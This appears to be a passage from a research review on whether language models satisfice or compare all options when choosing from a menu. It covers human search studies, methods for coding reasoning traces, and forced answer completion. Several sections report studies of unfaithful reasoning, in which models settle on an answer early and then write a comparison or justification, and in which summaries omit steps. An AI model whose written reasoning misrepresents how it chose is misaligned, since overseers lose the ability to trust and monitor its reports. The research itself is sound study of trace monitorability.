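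Thomas and colleagues got better results from a probabilistic version of satisficing, in which the chance of stopping rises with the time spent and the value of the best snack seen so far. At every menu size, the version in which looking at a snack also raises its value was the best fit for more people than any other model (19 to 32 of the 49). However, its advantage over a model in which people continually compare snacks was not statistically reliable, and the comparison model better explained why people tended to choose the snacks they looked at longest.

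The snack results may look less like satisficing than the arithmetic results because people can recognize a snack at a glance and look back at it with almost no effort, whereas each sum takes work. A language model with the whole menu in its prompt may be closer to the snack case.

Shoppers also go back to earlier options. De los Santos and colleagues studied records of online book purchases from 2002 and 2004. Among buyers who visited more than one shop on the day of purchase, 38% bought from a shop they had visited earlier rather than the last one. In 42% of those cases, the buyer had not yet visited every shop they were known to have used before, so a fixed threshold cannot explain the return. But only 10% of purchases involved more than one shop that day, so these clear violations of a fixed threshold make up about 1.6% of all purchases. Counting visits over the week before the purchase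 raises the figure to about 3.8%. Most buyers visited only one shop, which fits either rule.

Learning or a falling threshold could also explain the returns, so De los Santos and colleagues checked whether a good price ended the search. They compared buyers who visited only Amazon or only Barnes and Noble with buyers who visited both. The first shop's price was at least as low as the other's in 64% of the single-shop purchases and 62% of the two-shop purchases, so a low price did not seem to make people stop searching.

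De los Santos and colleagues concluded that shoppers were closer to deciding in advance how many shops to visit. Their records gave a price only when someone bought the book, so they had to fill in the other prices from purchases an average of 10.8 days away. Amazon also made about two-thirds of the sales, and many buyers may have gone there from habit. *Evaluating Search Cost Models*, a later working paper, reports that studies of consumer search support both searching sellers one at a time and searching a fixed number of them.

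### Harder options in chess

Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, devised a test that needs no record of the search. It examines how choices change when one good option becomes harder to evaluate. Suppose flat B is good enough, but its description becomes more confusing. A satisficer will more often misjudge B as unsatisfactory and move on to other flats. Someone who compares every flat will sometimes think B is much worse than it is and sometimes much better, and when B seems much better, they may choose it over flats that are just as good or better. So making B harder to judge should lead people to choose those flats more often if they satisfice and less often if they compare every flat.

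Chess endgames suit this test because computers have solved every position with up to six pieces, apart from a few special cases, so each legal move is known to lead to a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. Salant and Spenkuch measured a move's complexity by its depth, the number of moves to checkmate under perfect play, and its width, the number of replies open to the opponent. To check these measures, they asked nearly 4,000 players to judge individual moves. The players were less accurate on moves with greater depth or width.

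Salant and Spenkuch's main data cover about 227 million choices by some 237,000 experienced players on the chess website Lichess. The average position had about 21 legal moves, of which 15 or 16 were winning. When one winning move was more complex, players chose the other winning moves more often, as satisficing predicts. The result held when players had few moves to choose from and in games with long time limits, where full comparison would be easiest. Salant and Spenkuch could reject full comparison for more than 80% of the 61,337 players with at least 1,000 recorded decisions, even allowing for errors and for players considering only some of the moves.

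Players might avoid a deep winning move because they prefer to win quickly, even if they fully understand the move. Salant and Spenkuch therefore also compared moves of equal depth but different width. The wider moves led to slightly quicker wins, so a preference for quick wins should have made players favour them, but players chose them less often.

The chess study provides the strongest evidence from outside the laboratory against full comparison, but it supports satisficing less directly. It has no record of which moves the players considered or in what order, and another rule that avoids full comparison might produce the same pattern.

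### The dispute over verbal reports

A simpler way to learn how someone chose is to ask them, but psychologists have long disagreed about whether to believe the answers. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues against believing them. In one of their studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

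Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have been "shopping around", holding off on the early pairs in favour of the later ones. If so, the order in which people looked at the pairs affected their choice, but nobody mentioned it when explaining that choice.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by naming a plausible cause, which is sometimes the right one. In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs, including "ocean-moon", then named a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't measure how often people are wrong in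 general.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) made the case for using such reports in *Verbal Reports as Data*. Herbert Simon, the second author, had introduced satisficing 25 years earlier. They argued that people can report what they are paying attention to while it is still in short-term memory, as they do when thinking aloud during a task. People asked afterwards why they chose as they did may never have attended to the cause, and so have to infer one. On this view, the stocking buyers gave poor answers because they were asked for information they had never had.

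Ericsson and Simon accepted that even thinking aloud leaves gaps. People leave out steps that have become automatic and tend to fall silent when a task is demanding, so a shopper who never mentions flat C may still have considered it. They quoted the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

Later comparisons support thinking aloud. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* compared spoken reports with a complete computer record of the information people looked up. Thinking aloud affected how long people took, but not how much they looked up, the pattern of their search or the accuracy of their judgments. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that reports made during a decision revealed more of its steps than reports made afterwards.

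A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud because the model writes it before answering. An explanation requested after the answer is more like the ones the stocking buyers gave. But Ericsson and Simon's defence of thinking aloud depends on a theory of human short-term memory, and nothing guarantees that a model writes down what its computation is using at that moment. The models in Turpin and colleagues' experiment gave their explanations before answering, yet they never mentioned position, just as the stocking buyers hadn't.

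## Coding a reasoning trace as a sequence of examined options

To test a trace for the signatures of either rule, a researcher first has to record which options the model assessed, in what order, and how it judged each one. Psychologists used to do this by hand with transcripts of people thinking aloud, which kept their samples small. Language models can now do most of this coding. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded people talking through arithmetic puzzles and used language models to map the search in each of 4,947 transcripts. A researcher took more than eight hours on average to code 50 of them by hand, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded the full set in under two hours for $74.

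### From sentences to measures

The coder first splits the trace into units, usually sentences. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* uses sentences, as does *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which labels 410,991 of them by function, such as reading the problem, exploring or verifying. Its automatic labeller, GPT-5, matched the human label for 86% of 7,067 hand-coded sentences. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead marks exact stretches of text by character position. For a short menu, sentences are precise enough if the coder lets one sentence refer to several options.

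Next, the coder marks each option that a sentence names and decides whether the sentence assesses it or only mentions it. To count as an assessment, a fact or opinion about the option must be relevant to the choice. For example, "There are six flats, A to F" only mentions the flats.

Each assessment then gets a verdict label. The verdict in "B is good enough" compares B with a standard, while the verdict in "C is larger than B" compares C with another option. Some assessments, such as "A is cheap but far from the station", contain no verdict.

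The search order is the order in which the trace first assesses each option, which may differ from the order of the list. Hou and Tang coded only the start of the search, marking the first value a model tried in each logic puzzle. In 18 of 23 responses, the model OLMo began where the search procedure they attributed to it would begin, but gpt-oss-20b did so in only 10 of 24. The coder should therefore take the order from each trace, even when a model's usual order seems clear.

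The stopping position is the number of different options assessed in a trace, and coverage is that number divided by the size of the menu. On a single menu, either measure determines the other, but when menus differ in size, two traces can have the same stopping position and different coverage.

A revisit is a return to an option that the model has already assessed and moved on from, including a return to compare it with a new one. Consecutive sentences about the same flat make up one visit, and announcing the final choice doesn't count as a revisit. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for mapping traces, also labels the purpose of each return. A model may go back to check an earlier step or to try another path from it, and if it works out the same solution again, this is counted as forgetting. The purpose matters for menus too, because double-checking a flat before accepting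 it isn't evidence against satisficing.

### Two invented traces

These examples apply the scheme to the menu of six flats, worth 5, 7, 9, 6, 8 and 4. A satisficer with a threshold of 7 might leave a trace like the first.

| Sentence | Flats | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "There are six flats, A to F, and I need one that is affordable and near the station." | A to F | Mention only |
| 2. "A is cheap but forty minutes away, so it won't do." | A | New assessment, against a standard |
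| 3. "B is within budget and ten minutes away, which is good enough." | B | New assessment, against a standard |
| 4. "B's lease is twelve months, which is fine." | B | Same visit, against a standard |
| 5. "I'll recommend B." | B | Final decision, not counted |

The second is the kind a full comparer might leave.

| Sentence | Flats | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "A is cheap but forty minutes from the station." | A | New assessment, no verdict |
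| 2. "B is much closer than A for slightly more rent, so B is better." | B, A | New assessment of B, against A, with a revisit to A |
| 3. "C is larger than B for the same rent, so C is ahead." | C, B | New assessment of C, against B, with a revisit to B |
| 4. "D is smaller than C." | D, C | New assessment of D, against C, with a revisit to C |
| 5. "E is nearly as good as C but costs more." | E, C | New assessment of E, against C, with a revisit to C |
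| 6. "F has damp, which rules it out." | F | New assessment, against a standard |
| 7. "E has a balcony and C doesn't, but C is still better value." | E, C | Comparison, with revisits to both |
| 8. "I'll recommend C." | C | Final decision, not counted |

The codes give these measures:

| Measure | First trace | Second trace |
|---|---|---|
| Search order | A, B | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Stopping position | 2 | 6 |
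| Coverage | 2 of 6 (33%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Choice is the last new flat assessed | Yes | No |
| Revisits | 0 | 6 |
| Verdicts against a standard | 3 | 1 |
| Verdicts against another flat | 0 | 5 |

The results depend heavily on how the coder distinguishes mentioning an option from assessing it. Treating the opening sentence of the first trace as an assessment of all six flats would make a two-flat search look like a full comparison. Coverage would rise to 100%, the stopping position would become 6, and the sentences about A and B would become revisits.

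### The four-in-a-row study

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, applied a similar method on a much larger scale. They had 27 models play each other at four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. A player may take any empty square, so each turn has up to 36 options. They had access to complete traces from 14 of the models, which gave them 9,696 traces to analyze.

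GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree. The first level lists the squares the player considered for its next move, and the deeper levels list the replies it expected. Coding a choice from a menu of flats requires only the first level. Chen and colleagues call the number of entries at that level breadth, and it corresponds to the stopping position.

The researchers instructed GPT-5 to include only moves that the trace names explicitly, including quick tests and rejected moves. GPT-5 splits a phrase such as "row 2 cols 6,7,8" into three squares but ignores vague phrases such as "near the center". It lists moves in order of first mention and merges repeats.

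Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple program that picks out every coordinate in a trace. It found 18.1 coordinates per trace, while a human annotator marked 6.3 moves, because the traces also contain coordinates that only describe the board, as in "White has a piece at (1,3)".

To check GPT-5's work, an annotator drew the trees by hand for 140 traces, ten from each model, that had played no part in developing the instructions. Chen and colleagues measured similarity as one minus the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other, divided by the size of the larger tree. The average was 0.956. The table gives the share of traces on which GPT-5 and the annotator agreed exactly, then how well GPT-5 identified individual first-level moves:

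| Measure of agreement with the annotator | Result |
|---|---|
| Same breadth | 87.9% of traces |
| Same set of moves | 84.3% of traces |
| Identical tree | 75.0% of traces |
| First-level moves that GPT-5 found | 97.3% |
| GPT-5's first-level moves that the annotator also had | 97.7% |

GPT-5 miscounted the candidate moves in about one trace in eight. It overcounted in some traces and undercounted in others, so its total of 796 first-level moves was close to the annotator's 800. Its counts are accurate enough for averages over many menus, but less reliable for classifying a single trace.

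A study of stopping rules would need to change some of these procedures, such as merging repeated moves, which erases every revisit. Chen and colleagues made a second set of labels for an experiment on whether the written search causes the model's choice of move, and these labels could restore the revisits. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it discussed, so the order of the labels shows where the model returned to an earlier candidate. The labels also distinguish a verdict on one move from a comparison of several. In a check of 150 paragraphs, the annotator and Claude agreed every time on which ones announced the final decision, but Chen and colleagues give no agreement figure for verdicts and comparisons.

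They also give no figure for search order, because their similarity measure ignores the order of the candidate moves. Zeng and colleagues report similarities of 0.943 and 0.940 with human coding on an arithmetic puzzle, but acknowledge that two traces can score perfectly on their transition measure even if the steps come at different times. Anyone who wants to know where a search stopped should check the order by hand on a sample of traces.

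GPT-5 also received the final answer and was instructed to count the chosen move as one the player had considered. If a model wrote about A and B, then recommended E without assessing it, this rule would record the order A, B, E, the same as for a satisficer who stopped at E. It is safer to code the trace without the answer and flag any choice that the model did not assess in the trace.

Before modelling how the trees predicted moves, Chen and colleagues dropped every turn with fewer than two candidate moves. This suited their purpose, since a single candidate leaves no choice to model. But a satisficer with a threshold of 7 accepts the first flat on half of all shuffled menus, so the same exclusion here would discard half of its traces, including some of the clearest examples of early stopping.

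### Summarized traces

Chen and colleagues left out the other 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as players, because their developers provide only summaries that omit intermediate steps. Kargupta and colleagues excluded commercial models such as Gemini and GPT-4 for a similar reason.

Summarizing a trace probably makes the search look more like satisficing than it was, so collecting more summaries won't average out the error. Anthropic's developer documentation page *extended thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary, which preserves the key ideas and is more detailed in its first few lines. A flat that the model dismissed in half a sentence may not count as a key idea, and flats considered late in the search are likely to get less space.

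Users pay for the full reasoning, though, so the billed length is a rough check on whether the summary is complete. If the billed length keeps rising as more flats are added to the options, but the summary always discusses two, the summary is probably leaving out part of the search.

Coding the final answer instead doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues classed about 9% of DeepSeek-R1's text, including its trace, as exploration. For o3-mini, whose trace they couldn't see, the figure was 1%, close to that of models that don't reason at length before answering.

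### Options the model read but did not write about

Even a complete, accurately coded trace records only what the model wrote. If the prompt lists every option, an option missing from the trace may still have affected the choice, because the model processed the prompt before it started writing.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for this silent evaluation in two small models that answered four-option questions without written reasoning. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activations. A probe could often identify whether an option was correct as soon as the model had processed it. Another probe could identify the position of the winning option right after the last option, before the prompt asked for an answer. This probe still tracked the position of the winning text when the researchers shuffled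 the option letters, so it was not just detecting the letter the model was about to print.

Larger models also seem to value options as they read them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found that activations at the end of a task description predicted how strongly Gemma-3-27B preferred that task, with a correlation of 0.87 on tasks the probe had not seen. They then put two tasks in one prompt and shifted the activations on the two descriptions in opposite directions. Depending on the direction and size of the shift, the probability of choosing a given task ranged from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random shift of the same size had no effect. So a model's evaluation of an option while reading can control its choice, regardless of what it later writes.

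Reasoning models can also settle on an action early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from a model's activations whether it would call an outside tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning.

Models do seem to need written reasoning to make some choices. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested models on puzzles that require several steps of inference. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance when it had to answer directly, but got 51% right when it wrote out its reasoning. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe at the end of the prompt did not detect the final answer, though the model went on to solve nearly every puzzle.

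Han and colleagues also show that a probe that seems to detect a decision may instead be detecting the next name the model will write. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time, but a probe for the model's eventual answer did little better than chance. When Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions, however, the final answer was easier to detect than the next candidate, so the problem varies with the model, the task and the probe.

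How much a model can do silently probably depends on how much work each option takes. A model can judge a flat with a one-line description as it reads, but it may be unable to evaluate a long sum without writing out the steps. An option's absence from the trace is therefore better evidence that it played no part in the choice if it must be worked out with a long sum than if it is a flat described in one line. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, restrict their measurements to hard tasks for a similar reason. On an easy task, the trace may be a justification written for an answer the model already had.

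They use "coverage" differently, to mean that a trace contains all the reasoning a reader needs to reach the same answer. The first invented trace could score full marks on their measure because it makes a complete case for B, even though it covers only two of the six flats.

Coverage, as used here, is a lower bound on the number of options the model evaluated. The codes can sometimes show that the true number is higher. If the list order is random and the model works down it, the first flat it assesses should be the best on about a sixth of menus. If its traces open with the best flat far more often than that, the model must have learned something about the flats' values before it began writing. A more reliable way to avoid undercounting is to hide each option's details until the model opens it.

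### Coding errors and their direction

Grouped dismissals are a common source of error. Suppose the first trace also contained the sentence "The others are all further out." Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a coder would ignore it because it names no flat. Coverage would stay at two out of six, which could make the model look more like a satisficer than it is. Counting the sentence as four assessments would raise coverage to six out of six, but a model could write it without having weighed any of the four. It is best to report both figures. If the sentence names the flats, as in "D, E and F are over budget", the coder can count all three but can't tell in what order the model examined them.

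Restatements can bias the coding in the opposite direction, making a satisficer appear to compare options. If the first trace ended with "A was too far out, so B it is", a careless coder would record a revisit to A. A revisit should count only if it adds a fact, changes a verdict or makes a new comparison.

Combining codes from different coders can also introduce bias. When two people coded the same human transcript, Kargupta and colleagues kept the lower score. This is a cautious way to decide whether a behaviour is present, but for menus it would discard every assessment that only one coder noticed. Measured coverage would fall, again making the traces look more like satisficing.

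Wurgaft and colleagues used software to check each map for impossible steps, such as using a number the player didn't have, and asked the language model to correct them up to five times. A similar program could confirm that every coded flat is on the menu and appears in the sentence. It would not detect missing assessments, so people still need to code a sample, preferably with two coders per trace. In Wurgaft and colleagues' study, all seven language models tested agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other. Chen and colleagues had only one human tree for each trace, so their figures can't show how much of the disagreement came from traces that are hard for anyone to code.

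Even correct codes can mislead when the best option comes first. Suppose C is first in a shuffled list and the model writes only that C is large, cheap and close to the station. The trace has a stopping position of 1, but this doesn't show that the model satisficed. A satisficer with any threshold up to 9 would choose C, and so would a model that silently compared all six flats and wrote only about the best one. Counting this trace as an early stop would therefore overstate satisficing. Caplin, Dean and Martin had the same problem with their students, and did not count a student as having stopped if the student had selected the best option.

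A trace that examines only B and accepts it is different, because the model has settled for a 7 when a 9 was available. Only the menus that begin with the best flat need to be excluded, which is one in six if the order is random. With a threshold of 7, excluding them raises a satisficer's predicted average stopping position slightly, from 1.75 to 1.9.

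## How a trace can misreport the search, and what cutting it short reveals

Even an accurately coded trace will mislead if the model did not choose in the way the trace describes. The table lists five such mismatches, with examples from the six-flat menu.

| Mismatch | Example | What the trace wrongly suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Early choice, then a written comparison | The model settles on C at once, then writes about all six flats | Full comparison |
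| Silent comparison, then a note on the winner | The model compares all six flats while reading the prompt, then writes only about C | Satisficing |
| Habitual checking | The model accepts B, then goes back over A and B before answering | Full comparison |
| Brevity from training | The model weighs all six flats but has learned to write up only two | Satisficing |
| Unmentioned influence | The model picks B because it is second on the list, then writes about its rent | Either rule, depending on how many flats it writes about |

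### Choosing first and comparing afterwards

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace that reads like an unusually thorough comparison. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant and given four options. It wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. A coder would record full coverage and eight revisits. But a probe on the model's activations pointed to option B with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, and that confidence never changed, even while the model wrote about the other three options. Han and colleagues' finding that a probe can pick up the next name a model is about to write would not explain such a steady reading.

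A trace can even contain arguments for a choice that someone else imposed. When Esakkiraja and colleagues altered a model's activations to change its decision about calling a tool, the model often justified the new decision in the reasoning that followed.

The opposite mismatch occurs when the model has its answer before it writes and then mentions only that answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that on 67% of questions, a forecasting model made to answer without reasoning gave the same answer it usually gave after reasoning. On questions like these, the model could write one line about its choice and still give the same answer, and a reader could easily take the short trace as a sign that the search stopped early. But the match does not show that the model silently compared the alternatives, because a first impression could also produce the same answer.

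### Checking out of habit

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in mathematical traces from four reasoning models. Steps in which a model examined or revised its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the trace. For Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of these steps re-checked an earlier result, and about 85–95% of the re-checks only confirmed it. All four models reflected most on the set with some of the easier problems, so the checking does not seem to be a response to difficulty.

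A model with this habit may return to B several times after accepting it. The coding rule for revisits should exclude many of these checks, but it should still count a check in which the model gives a new reason for accepting B.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that checks leading to an explicit correction raised the share of correct steps from 64% to 84%. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realizations were about twice as common, per step, in traces where the model was not highly confident throughout as in traces where it was. These shifts seem to reflect real uncertainty more often than the routine re-checks do.

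The timing of a return also matters. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, analysed 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces on competition mathematics. On the 2024 problems, the first substantial reversal typically came after about 2,000 words in traces that ended in a correct answer and about 3,000 in those that ended in a wrong one. In the last twentieth of the trace, the chance that a segment contained such a reversal was 4–5% for correct traces and 21–25% for wrong ones. When a model chooses from a menu, a single early return to A may repair a misreading, and a cluster of late returns more likely means that the model is unsure, but neither is good evidence that it compared the options systematically.

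### Short traces and unmentioned influences

Developers often train models to reason in fewer tokens because long traces are slow and expensive. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this on three small reasoning models. One method cut responses off at a fixed budget during training, another put a target length in the prompt, and the third rewarded responses that were shorter than others to the same problem. In one case the traces became 75% shorter. If a model trained this way writes about only two flats, it may be because it was trained to be brief and not because it used a reservation threshold.

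Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested how informative the shorter traces were by having other models use them to predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. The traces helped significantly less than before in 11 of the 15 settings, mostly because the trained models answered less consistently, which makes them hard to predict from any trace. In one setting the traces became 65% shorter and slightly more helpful, so a short trace can still explain a choice well. These tasks had no long lists of options, though, so the results do not show whether shortened traces still mention the rejected ones.

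A model's choices can help show whether its traces misreport the search. If the traces cover two of six flats but the model keeps choosing the best of the six wherever it appears in the list, training has probably shortened the writing but not the search.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added misleading hints to medical questions, such as a statement that most colleagues favoured a particular answer. The models trained for brevity acknowledged the hints about as often as the original models did, except when the shortening was very heavy. This is encouraging for influences stated in the prompt. The influence of an option's position is harder to detect because no sentence in the prompt mentions it. For example, if a model wrote about all six flats, a bias towards the last one would look like full comparison.

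### How forced answer completion works

Forced answer completion can detect a choice that came before the written comparison. Datta, Zhao and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, use it as follows:

1. Let the model write a complete trace, and split it into n sentences.
2. Keep the prompt and the first i sentences, and delete the rest.
3. Add a marker that closes the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer, so that the model must name an option next.
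4. Record the option it names as its provisional answer, Aᵢ.
5. Repeat this for every i from 0 to n.

The result is an answer trajectory, (A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ), in which A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. The last switch is at

t* = max{i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁},

or t* = −1 if the answer never changes. The final answer is therefore in place from sentence t* + 1 onwards, and the researcher can count the tokens that come after it.

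Provisional answers often flip for a sentence or two and then flip back. Datta and colleagues remove these brief flips with a rule called hold-for-k, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared k times in a row:

Ãᵢ = Aᵢ if Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ = … = Aᵢ₋ₖ₊₁, and otherwise Ãᵢ = Ãᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the trajectory is C, C, B, C, C, C. The raw answers switch twice, with the last switch at t* = 2. Smoothing with k = 2 removes the single B, so the smoothed trajectory has no switches.

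Smoothing can also remove real switches when the menu is short. If a satisficer writes one sentence about A and one about B, B appears in the trajectory only once, and even k = 2 would remove it. A safer way to reduce the noise would be to phrase the request for an answer in several ways at each cut and record the most common reply.

The trajectory resembles Caplin, Dean and Martin's choice-process data, and their tests for switches to better options and for a threshold also apply to it. Both leave out the options that the chooser considered and rejected.

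Cutting a trace short differs from the students' experiment in two important ways. The students' payment rule affected their search, but cutting copies of a finished trace cannot affect the search that produced it. The students also began each round with an option worth $0, whereas a model with the menu in its prompt has to name a real flat even before it has written any reasoning.

The method requires the raw trace and a way to restart the model partway through it, so researchers use open-weight models, which they can run themselves.

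### What it should find on the six-flat menu

Flats A to F are worth 5, 7, 9, 6, 8 and 4. The table shows the provisional answer after the model has written about each flat.

| Process | Before reasoning | After A | After B | After C | After D | After E | After F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full comparison in listed order | Guess | A | B | C | C | C | C |
| Satisficing with a threshold of 7 | Guess | A | B | Trace has ended | – | – | – |
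| Early choice of C, then a written comparison | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Early choice of B, then a short justification | B | B | B | Trace has ended | – | – | – |

Full comparison and satisficing have the same trajectory up to B. After that, the trace alone distinguishes them, because a satisficing model stops at B while a model comparing every option reads on and finds C. Forced answer completion is more useful for distinguishing full comparison from an early choice of C, because the two can leave identical traces. If the model chose C early, its trajectory starts at C and stays there.

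A model that silently compared all six flats would also have C as its answer from the start, so the trajectory cannot show whether it compared them or had a hunch.

The first few answers are unreliable even if the model follows its rule perfectly. Suppose it has just rejected A, which is worth 5, and expects the other flats to be spread evenly between 0 and 10. An unread flat is worth 5 on average, so a model forced to answer at this point has no reason to prefer A to an unread one.

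A full comparison can include a long stretch of text after the last switch, because no later flat can displace the best one once the model has found it. On shuffled menus of n options, the average share of the list that comes after the best option is (n − 1)/(2n), which is 42% for six flats and 38% for four.

### Results by task

Datta and colleagues applied the method to five open-weight models, one at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the range of results across these six settings. The last two columns appear to cover only traces with at least one switch.

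| Task | Answer never switches | Never switches, after smoothing | Average tokens after the last switch | Share of reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, four options | 50–68% | 59–73% | 284–663 | 35–47% |
| Numeric answer | 8–31% | 13–38% | 307–1,280 | 25–51% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 63–100% | 9–148 | 16–65% |
| Selecting a tool | 87–99% | 96–100% | 37–647 | 24–53% |

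With four options, a blind guess would match the final answer only a quarter of the time. The models therefore usually had some information about the answer before they wrote anything. The reasoning still helped, because without it Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple choice and 60 on the numeric problems.

The long stretches after the last switch are less revealing. In the multiple-choice traces they average 35–47% of the reasoning, close to the 38% we would expect from a model that compared four options in order. Datta and colleagues treat this text as redundant because it does not change the answer, but a model that compares every option has to read the remaining ones to know that none is better.

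In tool selection, the task most like choosing from a menu, the models almost always named their final choice before any reasoning. This is strong evidence that the written reasoning seldom changed the choice. It is weaker evidence about the choice rule, because if only one tool suits the request, a model will pick it whether it satisfices, compares every option or acts on a first impression.

The study's headline figure, that Qwen3-4B's answer changes in only 32% of queries, averages over these very different tasks. A stable answer is also not always well informed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the answer never changed in 39% of traces, although only 5.2% of the answers were correct.

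Boppana and colleagues found a similar effect of difficulty in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared forced answers with another model's judgment of whether the trace so far had indicated an answer. On general-knowledge questions, forced answers predicted the final choice long before the other model could from reading the trace. On graduate-level science questions, the two methods improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, so its written reasoning seemed to track how the answer formed. The contrast between the two kinds of question was weaker for GPT-OSS. Menus with short descriptions are probably closer to the general-knowledge questions.

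Other studies have found decisions that form late. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026), which mostly uses mathematical problems, reports early commitment in fewer than 5% of cases. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model that reasoned before deciding whether to intervene showed little sign of its decision until near the end of its reasoning. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe could read the decision from the prompt alone. The same model may therefore decide at different times depending on whether it reasons before answering.

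### Reasoning after the answer

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, estimate that 41–52% of reasoning tokens come after a model has already reached its final answer. They tested a program that stopped a model only if its latest steps repeated earlier ones and the answers it gave when forced to answer early were confident and stable. The program removed 26% of the tokens on average without reducing accuracy.

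A simpler program that stopped when consecutive forced answers agreed did much worse. It cut the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model from 58% to 35%. The model had often settled temporarily on an answer it would have corrected later.

Later reasoning can also do harm. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) made the model answer at points throughout each trace and noted when the correct answer first appeared. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 gave the right answer at some point in 78% of traces but finished with it in 56%, so in 22% of traces it had the right answer and then lost it.

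This measure counts even a momentary switch to the right answer, so a model that switches among four options will sometimes be counted because of a lucky guess. But luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in tests of models that reason about images, the loss rate was higher for open-ended questions (24%), where lucky guesses are rare, than for multiple choice (11%).

A model that moves from C to a worse flat is neither satisficing nor comparing accurately. Caplin, Dean and Martin's first test would detect the mistake, because the provisional choice has become worse. If this happened often, full comparison with errors would describe the model better than either basic rule.

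### Search without text

A model can also search without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its internal state through the same layers many times before it produces a word. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so it can answer after any of them. This let Cui and Ye read its provisional answer after each of 30 passes without cutting off any text.

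The model answered 260 four-choice questions, each with the options in 25 random orders. At first it gave the four options roughly equal probability. Then it favoured one, typically the option closest in meaning to the question. When asked what starfish are, for example, it favoured "fish" before moving to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three passes, then another took the lead for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases, and 52% of the reversals ended at the correct answer. The model explored for 54% more passes when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated to the question.

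If ordinary models do something similar while reading a menu, they could favor one option, switch to another, and then write a trace that mentions only the winner. That search would not fit our definition of satisficing, because Huginn's options gained and lost probability together and the model did not examine them one at a time. When no option was correct, the model stayed undecided through all 30 passes. Cui and Ye interpret this as a search that ends only when it finds something, which would suggest a threshold, but a model that compared four equally poor options would also stay undecided.

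The evidence comes from one small model with an unusual design, so it shows that search without text is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

### What a forced answer leaves open

A forced answer may come from a different process than the one that produces the final choice, because the model has to name something even if it has not settled on anything. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, cut mathematical traces at the same points and asked for the answer in two different wordings. The two wordings got different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time in the final third. An early answer may therefore depend on how the researcher asks for it.

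A model may repeat a forced answer without having settled on it. On one problem, a model gave the wrong answer 37 ten times in a row when forced to answer, before reaching the correct answer, 46. Two annotators examined 134 cases in which repeated forced answers agreed on a wrong result, and judged that the model had settled on the answer in only 25% of them. In 57%, the model had not yet settled on any answer and the forced answer was a placeholder, while 19% were artefacts of the answer format. Hold-for-k smoothing would keep many of these placeholders because they last too long to count as brief flips.

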